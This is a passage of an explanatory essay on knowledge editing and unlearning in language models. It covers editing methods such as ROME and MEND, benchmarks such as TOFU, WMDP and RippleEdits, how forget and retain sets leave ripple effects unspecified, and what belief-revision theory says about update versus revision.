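# Ripple effects of editing one fact in a language model: which related beliefs should change, and how to test them

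## Editing, unlearning and the usual tests

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact that a language model has learned, without retraining the model from scratch. The related practice of unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses certain information, often without replacing it. Both exist because a large model is expensive to train and its training data may be outdated, wrong, private or dangerous.

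Suppose a model's training data end in early 2023, so it answers that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. He moved to Inter Miami later that year, and an engineer edits the model to give the new club. The model's answer about his league should then change too, from the French Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer. Its answer about his country of residence should very likely change, because footballers mostly live near their clubs, although playing for a Florida club does not strictly entail living in the United States. Its answer about his birthplace (Rosario, Argentina) should stay the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the Messi edit to argue that anyone evaluating an edit must check related facts as well as the edited one.

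### Fact triples and edit requests

Most work on editing represents a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). An *edit request* is an instruction to change the object a model associates with a given subject and relation, turning $(s, r, o)$ into $(s, r, o^*)$. Requests made together must be consistent. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edit thousands of facts at once and require that no two requests give different objects for the same subject and relation.

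The triple doesn't specify whether a new object should replace the old one or be added to it. A player has one club at a time, so a new club replaces the old one, but a person can have several siblings, so adding one should leave the others in place. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting a fact it lacks. The triple also has no slot for a date or for the reason the fact changed.

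People make these requests for different reasons. A fact may have changed, as when a country gets a new prime minister, or the model may have been wrong in the first place; *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives both as reasons for editing. A company may want a model to hold facts about its own products. Some researchers edit to find out where a network stores facts, and they prefer to insert false ones because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training. The reasons for removal are different. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants language models to stop answering questions about them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack.

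### Ways of making the change

*Weight editing* makes the change by altering the model's parameters. A much-used method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). It treats one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector standing for the subject retrieves a value vector standing for what the model holds about that subject. The editor computes a key $k_*$ for "Messi", searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", and replaces the matrix with

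$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ holds exactly, while the squared error on the pairs already in the table stays as small as possible. (Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the value that the old matrix returned. The added term is one column times one row, hence "rank one".)

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this to thousands of facts and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) reduces the difference between the two methods to one condition: ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT requires only the best least-squares fit.

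MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary finetuning would change the weights to make the new answer more likely. Auxiliary networks, trained beforehand on example edits, convert this gradient into a more targeted update. These networks can be small because the gradient at a layer for a single example is a rank-one matrix.

Low-rank finetuning is simpler. The engineer freezes the original matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two on the new fact by gradient descent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses such low-rank adapters to remove knowledge from a model.

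*In-context editing* leaves the parameters unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt before the question, as in "Messi now plays for Inter Miami. Which league does he play in?" The model can attend to this sentence when it answers, but the edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. The method can also fail because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a model's predictions do not always follow what its prompt states. Their system, SERAC, stores edits in a separate memory. A classifier estimates whether any stored edit is relevant to a new question. If one is, a second, small model answers the question; otherwise, the unedited base model does.

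Unlearning by finetuning trains a model further with part of the goal reversed. The engineer needs a *forget set* of examples whose content the model should lose, and usually a *retain set* of examples on which it should behave as before. The crudest method, gradient ascent, makes the correct answers in the forget set less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so the engineer minimises $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the usual training loss. Another method trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions from the forget set. Li and colleagues instead change the network's internal activations. They push the activations on hazardous text towards those they associate with a novice, and keep the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

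### Three tests for an edit

Researchers who propose an editing method nearly always report three scores. For the Messi edit the questions might run as follows.

| Test | Example question | Answer that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edit itself (efficacy) | Which team does Lionel Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Paraphrase (generalisation) | At which club would you find Messi today? | Inter Miami |
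| Unrelated fact (specificity) | What continent is Mount Whillans found on? | Whatever was correct before the edit |

Most of the test material comes from two datasets. The older, zsRE ("zero-shot relation extraction"), consists of questions about relations, with paraphrases. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 zsRE records, each with one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and counted how often the correct answer was the model's top prediction. They then built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Its edits are false statements to which the model initially assigns a low probability, so a method gets no credit for slightly raising the probability of a statement that was already fairly likely. An edit passes the first test if the new object becomes more probable than the old one.

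CounterFact also changes the third test. Instead of a random fact, it uses neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old object is correct. After the Messi edit, a neighbour question would be "Which team does Marquinhos play for?", and the answer should still be Paris Saint-Germain. Editing mostly damages facts about related subjects, and a randomly chosen fact is seldom about one of these. On zsRE, the unedited GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of the unrelated facts right, and after editing, all seven methods and variants that Meng and colleagues compared scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. On CounterFact, plain finetuning cut the share of neighbour prompts on which the model preferred the correct object from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME left it at 75.4%. In one of their examples, the false edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" led the MEND-edited model to give medicine as the field of another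 physicist, Robert Millikan.

CounterFact adds two checks on longer text. One tests for repetitive output, and the other tests whether a passage about the subject resembles passages about other subjects that share the new property. The second check relates to the consequences of an edit, but it measures only overlap in vocabulary.

The three standard tests don't check which league the model now puts Messi in. Mitchell and colleagues came closer to testing such consequences when they defined the *scope* of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. When the edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, its scope includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the office. They tested some questions of this kind. They also acknowledged that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so they trained their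 editor with examples of what should and should not change. That is a reasonable way to build an editor, but whoever picks the examples still has to decide what should change.

### Forget and retain scores

Unlearning studies usually report two scores, one for how much of the forget set the model has lost and one for how well it still does on other material. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) names TOFU and WMDP as the two most widely used benchmarks.

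For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and finetuned models on all the pairs. The task is then to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenters control where the model's information about them comes from, and they can train a reference model on only the retain set, the data about the remaining authors. Unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from this reference model.

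The comparison uses what Maini and colleagues call the truth ratio. For a question $q$, with a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $A$ of wrong answers in the same format,

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of the answers. If the invented Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a model that still holds this will give "historical fiction" a higher probability than "romance", and $R$ will be low, even if the model has stopped producing the original sentence. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of $R$ over the forget set in the unlearned model with its distribution in the reference model. A high p-value is good news here, since it means the test cannot tell the two apart. When the task was to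 forget 1% of the authors, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried got past the customary threshold of 0.05.

TOFU measures what the model retains with *model utility*, which covers three sets of questions increasingly distant from the forgotten authors: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Three measures on each set give nine numbers, and Maini and colleagues take their harmonic mean so that one very bad result pulls the total down. They aim to make the model forget everything about a person, and leave aside the case where it should forget a single answer about someone it otherwise continues to know, which is the case closest to the Messi edit.

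WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real knowledge with about four thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous information without revealing it. The forget score is accuracy on these questions, and guessing would yield 25%. For the retain score, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Their method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

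"Retain set" means slightly different things in TOFU and WMDP. TOFU uses its retain set both for training and as part of the score. For WMDP, Li and colleagues train with Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia text, and score with MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does the same. Both papers look especially at the MMLU subjects closest to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the overall score can hide losses. Li and colleagues found that their method preserved accuracy in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered it in virology and computer security. WMDP has no reference model to show how a network without the hazardous material would have answered.

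### Two senses of "ripple effect"

The changes these tests don't check are called ripple effects, a term researchers use in two opposing senses. Cohen and colleagues define an edit's ripple effect as the set of fact triples that a model must add, modify or delete to reflect the state of the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks whether these changes take place. Messi's league is one of them, so a model that still places him in Ligue 1 fails the test.

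Rinberg and colleagues use "ripple effect" to mean any unintended change in semantically related knowledge after an intervention, whether or not the two are logically related. In their example, a model that unlearns anthrax may also lose knowledge of flu, vaccines and basic immunology. Their benchmark, RippleBench, measures how much accuracy a model loses on topics increasingly distant from the target. They acknowledge that some of this spread is unavoidable, because a model can sometimes rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments of knowledge, and removing the capability completely would mean removing those fragments too.

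So "this method has a small ripple effect" is a criticism in the first sense and usually praise in the second. It is less confusing to use *ripple effect* for any change in answers about other facts that accompanies an edit or removal, and separate terms for whether the change was right. A *dependent fact* is one that should change, or become less certain, because of the edit or removal, and a *preserved fact* is one that should not change. A correct change in a dependent fact is a *desirable ripple effect*, and a change in a preserved fact is *collateral damage*. If the edited model's answer for Messi's league changes to Major League Soccer, that is a desirable ripple effect, but if its answer for his birthplace changes to Miami, that is collateral damage. His country of residence is also a dependent fact, even though the edit does not determine it, because a model that gave France a high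 probability should now give it a much lower one.

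## Why forget and retain sets leave the rest unspecified

Gradient difference is one case of a general recipe. Most methods that unlearn by finetuning minimise a sum of two terms, which *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) calls the forget loss and the retain loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{f}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{r}(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget examples, the retain loss falls as it gets better at the retain examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight retention gets.

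The forget and retain losses depend only on what the model does with the examples in those two sets, so two models can reach the same minimum and still answer a question outside both sets differently. Training will still affect that answer, because all of a model's answers depend on shared parameters, but the objective doesn't distinguish a right effect from a wrong one.

Researchers usually define the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set, but nobody trains or tests on all of it. *CURaTE* (2026) reports retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks. The definition also misclassifies some facts. If a document states a consequence of the deleted fact but not the fact itself, it belongs to the retain set, so the model is supposed to keep believing that consequence. *GRU* (2025) says the purpose of retention is to preserve performance on data "unrelated" to the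 forget set, which leaves open what should happen to related data.

For each example, the objective also only lets training lower the old answer's probability or keep it the same. But a dependent fact may need a new answer, or the old answer with a lower probability.

### The prime minister in 2020

In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, a talk at an unlearning workshop at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Peter Hase considered a model that must unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. He asked what else should change, including whether the model should give a different number of men who have held the office and whether it should still name the deputy prime minister.

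Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who was the UK prime minister in 2020?" and several paraphrases, with the answer Boris Johnson. The retain set contains questions about other countries' leaders and general knowledge. Here is how two unlearned models might answer five related questions that are in neither set.

| Question | Original model | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
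| Who succeeded Theresa May as prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | I don't know |
| Who led the Conservative Party in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | I don't know |
| How many men had been prime minister by the end of 2020? | 53 | 53 | 52 or 53 |
| Who was deputy prime minister in 2020? | Dominic Raab | Dominic Raab | I don't know |
| Who was mayor of London in 2010? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |

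Both models output "I don't know" for every forget question and answer every retain question as before, so their scores are identical. But Model A has forgotten almost nothing, because anyone can work out the answer by asking it who succeeded May and when that person left office. This doesn't work with Model B. Its hedged answer about the number of men is also correct, because if May's successor is unidentified, the total depends on whether that person was a man. But Model B has also lost Dominic Raab's name, though the name doesn't reveal who the prime minister was. (Strictly, nobody held the title of deputy prime minister that year. Raab was first secretary of state and stood in while Johnson was in hospital.) A model that had forgotten Johnson's years as mayor as well would get the same two scores.

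Longer lists help with some of these questions. The engineer can add May's successor to the forget set and the mayoralty to the retain set, but the number of men fits in neither. If it were in the forget set, training would push the probability of "53" towards zero, although 53 is still the likelier total. Training would keep that probability as high as before if the number were in the retain set.

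A third list, of new answers, would allow for this, and some unlearning methods do train on substitute facts. Whoever writes the list must first decide what should change, and the substitutes must also fit together. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that substitutes can become inconsistent as their number grows, sometimes without any two directly contradicting each other. One sample might make Jeremy Hunt prime minister in 2020, while another makes Michael Gove the only prime minister between Theresa May and Liz Truss, a period that includes 2020.

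### Hase's argument, and the work since

Hase treats unlearning as a special case of *belief revision*, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts new information. In unlearning, the agent drops an old belief, as it does in ordinary revision, but doesn't adopt a new one in its place. The classical theory, which dates from 1985, assumes an agent that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Language models don't do this, so Hase considers much about the ideal an open problem. He says that unlearning a claim should result in "a state of appropriate uncertainty", but the usual objective has no term for that uncertainty.

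His case against forget and retain sets starts from the premise that some ripple effects are desirable. If so, a method that changes nothing outside the forget set has not done the job. He adds that ripple effects are "highly subjective", so nobody can simply read the right ones off the request. Some papers on model editing reflect this by testing related facts, as Cohen and colleagues do with RippleEdits. Unlearning papers, to his knowledge, did not. Hase concludes that unlearning is not well defined and that its evaluations suffer as a result. (Unclear scope is one of three difficulties he picked from a list of twelve that he and his colleagues had published in 2024.)

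The question about May's successor is good evidence that some ripple effects are desirable, and it shows that their desirability isn't always subjective. Whoever succeeded May in 2019 and stayed until 2022 was prime minister in 2020, so a model that retains those dates is inconsistent if it can still name May's successor but not the prime minister in 2020. Raab is a better example of where reasonable people differ.

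The claim about unlearning papers was already a little too strong in July 2025, because *Evaluating deep unlearning in large language models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, October 2024) had covered deep unlearning, which means removing a fact so that nobody can deduce it from the facts the model still holds. Several later papers, including RippleBench, also test related facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) bases its tests on six types of logical inference. One is substitution, which relies on the rule that if "Boris Johnson" and "Theresa May's successor" refer to the same person, whatever is true of one is true of the other. A fact removed under one description may therefore remain in the model under the other.

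*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) deals with an AI agent's separate memory, such as its stored notes and the summaries it makes from them. The system keeps a graph of which summary came from which memory. When someone deletes a memory, the system follows the links and removes or flags whatever depended on that memory. No comparable record exists for a network's weights.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores related questions separately from general knowledge. In a test of making a Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the gradient difference method cut accuracy on the nearest group of related questions from 44.0% to 8.0%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%. The drop on related questions would be a serious loss if they all concern facts the model should keep, and the scoring treats them all as such.

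Hase's claim is now out of date, but the newer tests only partly answer his complaint. They mostly check whether someone can still deduce the removed fact, or whether nearby facts survived. Neither kind covers the model's belief about how many men have been prime minister, which should become slightly less certain. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists defining what to erase and what to preserve as one of the field's persistent challenges.

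### Unlearning as suppression

As an objection to his own view, Hase suggested that unlearning may have little to do with belief. People may want it to prevent data leakage, resist extraction attacks, or filter a model's outputs. If a company wants a model never to output a customer's phone number, it doesn't matter whether the model's other beliefs are coherent.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) strengthens this objection. It distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the parameters, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely, and neither guarantees the other. Most unlearning methods for generative models suppress outputs, and Bogen and colleagues think such methods resemble alignment techniques more than unlearning. On this account, Model A's fault is that it leaks, and its failure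 to hedge about the number of men doesn't matter.

I think the objection succeeds against the demand for coherent beliefs, but anyone suppressing a fact must still work out which other answers would reveal it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without any data about a certain person. When a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model's output reveals the person's health status, based on what the model learned about many similar people. A forget set made of direct questions would not detect this.

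Resistance to extraction also depends on how the forget and retain sets are related. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and scored 29.9% on the forget questions. After finetuning on five retain-set samples, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. This suggests that unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

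Feng and colleagues show that such results can have another cause. They finetuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on held-out questions about other invented authors, even though facts about one author should not help answer questions about another. The questions evidently share patterns unrelated to knowledge of the authors. Evaluators assume that the forget and retain sets are independent, but Feng and colleagues warn that successful unlearning may be impossible when they are not.

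### The retrained model as a standard

A more ambitious reply to Hase is to use a retrained model as the standard, so that nobody needs to list the right consequences. The engineer removes the forget data from the training set and retrains from scratch, and the unlearned model should answer as the retrained one does. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as the goal of unlearning, and TOFU applies it on a small scale with its reference model.

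The idea has an exact form in probability theory. A Bayesian learner's belief in each setting of the parameters is proportional to a prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data. If the forget and retain data are independent given the parameters, then

$$p(\theta \mid D_f, D_r) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(D_r \mid \theta)\,p(D_f \mid \theta).$$

Dividing by the last factor and rescaling leaves $p(\theta \mid D_r)$, the belief the learner would have formed from the retained data alone. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) characterises exact deletion for Bayesian learners and for two other formal accounts of belief. Exact deletion determines all the ripple effects, because every other belief changes exactly as far as it rested on the deleted data. For example, the learner would no longer be certain that the total was 53 men, and would divide its belief between 52 and 53.

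This is a good definition of what it means to forget certain documents, but Hase's request was to forget a fact. Many documents imply that Johnson was prime minister in 2020 without stating it, such as reports of his election victory in December 2019 and his resignation in 2022. If the engineer deletes only the documents that state the fact, the retrained model may well infer it from the others and answer "Boris Johnson". By the standard of retraining, the unlearned model should then give the same answer, so it would pass without forgetting anything. If the engineer deletes every document that bears on the fact, the retrained model loses much of its knowledge of recent British politics.

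In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) notes that the statement "Joe Biden is the US president" is scattered through news articles, books and casual messages. He asks whether unlearning Biden should extend to the colour of Biden's cat. Bogen and colleagues say that the retrained standard requires "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs" about what to include. I think this objection is decisive, because choosing the documents requires the same judgement about what the fact is related to that retraining was supposed to replace.

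Even after the documents are chosen, evaluators usually can't predict how the retrained model would answer. Liu points out that it might be uncertain or confidently wrong. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a large model to find out costs too much, so evaluators use proxies instead.

There is also a problem with reaching the standard. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, say that an unlearned model is *retrain equivalent* if its predictions on a test set differ from the retrained model's by no more than a small average amount. They consider *local* methods, which use only gradients from the forget set, and prove their result for linear regression with more parameters than data. Two copies of a model learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, so their weights start with a difference $\Delta_0$.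 Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same $k$ forget examples, with inputs $X$, answers $y$ and step size $\eta$. Each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{T}(X\theta - y)$ to the weights. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels $y$, and after $t$ steps the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{T}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0.$$

The matrix in brackets stretches every direction spanned by the forget examples, so the part of the difference in those directions grows exponentially. The two copies' predictions also move apart, so the copies cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

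Yu and colleagues then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, finetuning each on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and inserted the refusals at one of four positions. Without the refusals, the sequence is the same in every case, so all four versions of a model have the same retrained counterpart.

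The versions nevertheless responded differently to the same unlearning procedure. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned the refusals by gradient ascent, their average log-probability fell by 14.9 if the refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 if they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. Another experiment trained a smaller Llama model in six different orders, then made it unlearn one phrasing of an unsafe reply. With four of the orders, only that phrasing became less likely, while with the other two an equivalent phrasing did too. Whether forgetting spread to a paraphrase, which is a basic ripple effect, therefore depended on the training order.

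Yu and colleagues state that the result has limits. It applies to plain gradient ascent but not to methods that use retain data, such as the full objective with its retain loss. It also concerns whether a method can reach the target, and a target may be correct even if current methods miss it. Still, if models trained on the same data in different orders behave differently, "the model retrained on the rest" is not fully specified until someone fixes the order. The retrained standard works best when an experimenter controls where each fact comes from, as in TOFU, and gives much less guidance about facts learned from the open web.

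### How the choice of examples changes the result

An engineer who has no retrained model to copy depends on the examples in the forget and retain sets. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, measured how much the choice of retain examples matters when a model must forget particular people. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten well-known figures and a version of Llama 2 forget 1% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset.

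Chang and Lee compared three kinds of neighbouring question. If the model is to forget J. K. Rowling, a *domain neighbour* concerns someone in the same profession, such as Mark Twain, and an *entity neighbour* concerns someone closely connected with her, such as Emma Watson. A *syntactic neighbour* has the same sentence pattern as a forget question, as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" does with "When was J. K. Rowling born?" To compare sentence patterns, they masked the names, counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other, and divided by the length of the longer question.

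They tried four unlearning methods and tuned each to forget about equally well. Performance fell most on the syntactic neighbours, and the drop did not differ significantly between the domain and entity neighbours. Performance fell even further on questions that were neighbours in both pattern and subject. The syntactic neighbours were also the most useful retain examples. Training on them preserved performance on other syntactic neighbours better than training on the alternatives did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points with one form of retain loss and 7.35 with another. On the remaining questions, it did about as well as the alternatives.

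In Hase's example, a question such as "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 2020?" would therefore be more at risk than one about the Conservative Party, although it has less to do with Johnson. I'm not sure syntax is the right explanation, because questions with the same pattern usually ask about the same relation, such as date of birth, and the difference persisted when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions. They tested only mid-sized models and only the forgetting of people. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a similar effect for single facts. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupted superficially similar facts, because the network's internal activations are nearly the same for all of them.

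A general retain score can miss such differences. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes an experiment that cut the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 while keeping the amount of training constant. The MMLU score was 56.6% with the full set and 56.0% with the smallest, but a score for material close to the forget set rose from 41.8% to 51.8%.

The forget set can also be wrong. A person who asks a company to delete their data can't see which details the model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, simulated this with 20 of TOFU's authors and 15 questions about each. For each author, the model had learned the answers to ten questions, and a deletion request covered five of those ten. In a second condition, the request also covered the five questions whose answers the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answer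 before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Questions | Before | Request covers five learned facts | Request also covers five unlearned facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set (other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request was incomplete, the model lost the omitted facts about the same people hardly more than it lost facts about strangers, so the apparent forgetting in the middle row is mostly general damage. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved the intended forgetting and did much more harm to the retain set.

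Kim and colleagues explain both results with an approximation. After one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, the loss on any other set of questions $D$ changes by

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. An answer therefore changes to the extent that its gradient points the same way as the forget set's gradient, whether or not the two facts have any logical connection. Gradients from the never-learned facts overlapped widely with those of the retain set. *PrivUn* (2026) reports a matching pattern for personal data, where ripple effects did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks.

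As a remedy, Kim and colleagues repeatedly prompt the model for claims about a person and build the forget set from those it reproduces consistently. The procedure cannot identify which document a claim came from, and it includes false claims if the model repeats them consistently.

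## Deciding what the request means and which answers are acceptable

Choosing good test questions requires knowing what the requester means, and the wording of a request often doesn't make that clear. Take "Messi plays for Inter Miami" again. The requester may mean that Messi has changed clubs since the model's training data ended, or that the model had the wrong club all along. They may want the model only to suppose that he moved, perhaps to estimate the effect on ticket prices in Florida. Or they may want it to believe the sentence even though it is false, as researchers do when they insert a counterfactual to study a network.

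We can distinguish the four cases with questions about the past, but not with the standard efficacy test, because the answer to "Which club does Messi play for?" is Inter Miami in all four.

| Question | He has moved | The model had the wrong club | Suppose he plays there | Adopt this falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which club does he play for now? | Inter Miami | Inter Miami | Inter Miami, while the supposition lasts | Inter Miami |
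| Which club did he play for in January 2023? | Paris Saint-Germain | Probably Inter Miami | Paris Saint-Germain | Up to the requester |
| Did he win the French league in 2022? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Up to the requester |

Correcting a footballer's current club also casts doubt on earlier seasons, because footballers usually stay at a club for years. A model that had the wrong club for Messi should become less confident about where he played the season before. If an evaluator mistakes his real transfer for a correction, the tests will reward the model for wrong answers about where he played in 2022. If the edit is deliberately false, only the requester can say whether Messi is supposed to have arrived in Miami last week or spent his whole career there.

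In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that almost all evaluations measure how well a method turns true answers into false ones, although users mostly want errors fixed. They add that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief, so these tests may make a method look better than it is. One remedy they suggest is to test with facts that became true after the model's training data ended.

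RippleEdits, the benchmark of related facts, mixes several kinds of request. Some of its edits are recent additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Others are false statements about real subjects, such as that the capital of France is London, and Cohen and colleagues use some of these to simulate correcting errors. Their in-context method puts "Imagine that" before the new fact even when the fact is true, which makes every edit a supposition.

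### Update and revision

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, introduced separate terms for changing a knowledge base because the world has changed and for correcting a mistaken belief. An *update* records a change in the world, such as a company raising Joe's salary by 5%. A *revision* incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same.

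*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example of why the distinction matters for related facts. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, each with a light that comes on when something moves inside and then stays on. She believes the lights are either both on or both off. She then comes to believe the light in room B is on. If she saw this in a camera image and is certain that nobody has entered either room, she should conclude that the light in room A is on too. But if she watched a robot enter room B and trigger the light, she learns nothing about room A.

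The two results come from different operations on the situations she considers possible, which are (on, on) and (off, off), with room A first. Revision discards every situation that conflicts with the new sentence and leaves (on, on). Update takes the situations one at a time and changes each just enough to make the sentence true. The situation (on, on) stays as it is, (off, off) becomes (off, on), and the agent keeps both. If $W$ is the set of situations she considers possible, and $f(w, \varphi)$ stands for the situations closest to $w$ in which the new sentence $\varphi$ is true, then

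$$W_{\text{update}} = \bigcup_{w \in W} f(w, \varphi), \qquad W_{\text{revision}} = \{\,w \in W : \varphi \text{ is true in } w\,\}.$$

The formula for revision works only if $\varphi$ is true in at least one of the situations in $W$. If the agent firmly believed the opposite, $\varphi$ is false in all of them, and she has to look outside $W$. Most edit requests are like this, because the model already gives a definite answer that the requester wants to replace.

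Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* that the contrast between a static and a changing world is too simple. In one of his examples, on Monday Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the mathematics lab. On Tuesday an observer hears that one of them has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday the observer hears that Charles now heads the mathematics lab. Lab heads tend to stay for a long time, so the observer should conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice is still in her post.

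The world has changed in this example, but revision gives the right answer as long as every belief is dated. Wednesday's news rules out one of the possibilities left open on Tuesday. Update fails here because it changes each possible situation separately, including the one in which Alice resigned, so her position stays in doubt. Lang concludes that updating by a sentence means "make it true", like sending a robot to dismiss Bob and appoint Charles whatever it finds, and getting no report back.

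Edit requests usually start from a news report or a correction, which is an observation in Lang's sense, so his argument favours dated facts. "Messi has played for Inter Miami since July 2023" determines every answer in the column headed "He has moved". The formal theories can't replace the date because, as Bonanno notes, nothing in the axioms for update or revision represents whether the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, trace the main differences between the two operations to what the agent believes at the start. In revision, for instance, the agent is certain that the propositions she uses to describe the world keep their truth values.

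### Supposing and learning

Supposing something and learning it can also lead to different answers. Bonanno imagines a colleague, Louis, who avoids every social gathering and whom everyone believes to be afraid of company. Someone who supposes that Louis went to yesterday's party would say he was anxious and left early. But someone who learned from a reliable source that he went might decide he isn't afraid of company, and would then have no reason to think he left early. Learning something can overturn background beliefs that supposing it leaves in place. Bonanno cites an experiment in which people changed their estimate of one event less when they supposed another event than when they learned of it.

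Suppose a model is told that Messi plays for Inter Miami, and someone asks it in early 2023 whether the club can afford one of the best-paid players in the world. If the model has learned the claim as news, it should infer that the club found the money to pay him. But if the test prompt begins with "Imagine that", the model may reasonably answer that his wages would strain the club's finances, and it would be unfair to mark that answer against an answer key written for real news.

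### The AGM theory and the ranking it needs

The classical theory of belief revision, from 1985, is known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its eight rules govern what an agent may believe after accepting a new sentence:

- She believes the new sentence.
- She believes everything that follows from her new beliefs.
- Her new beliefs are consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
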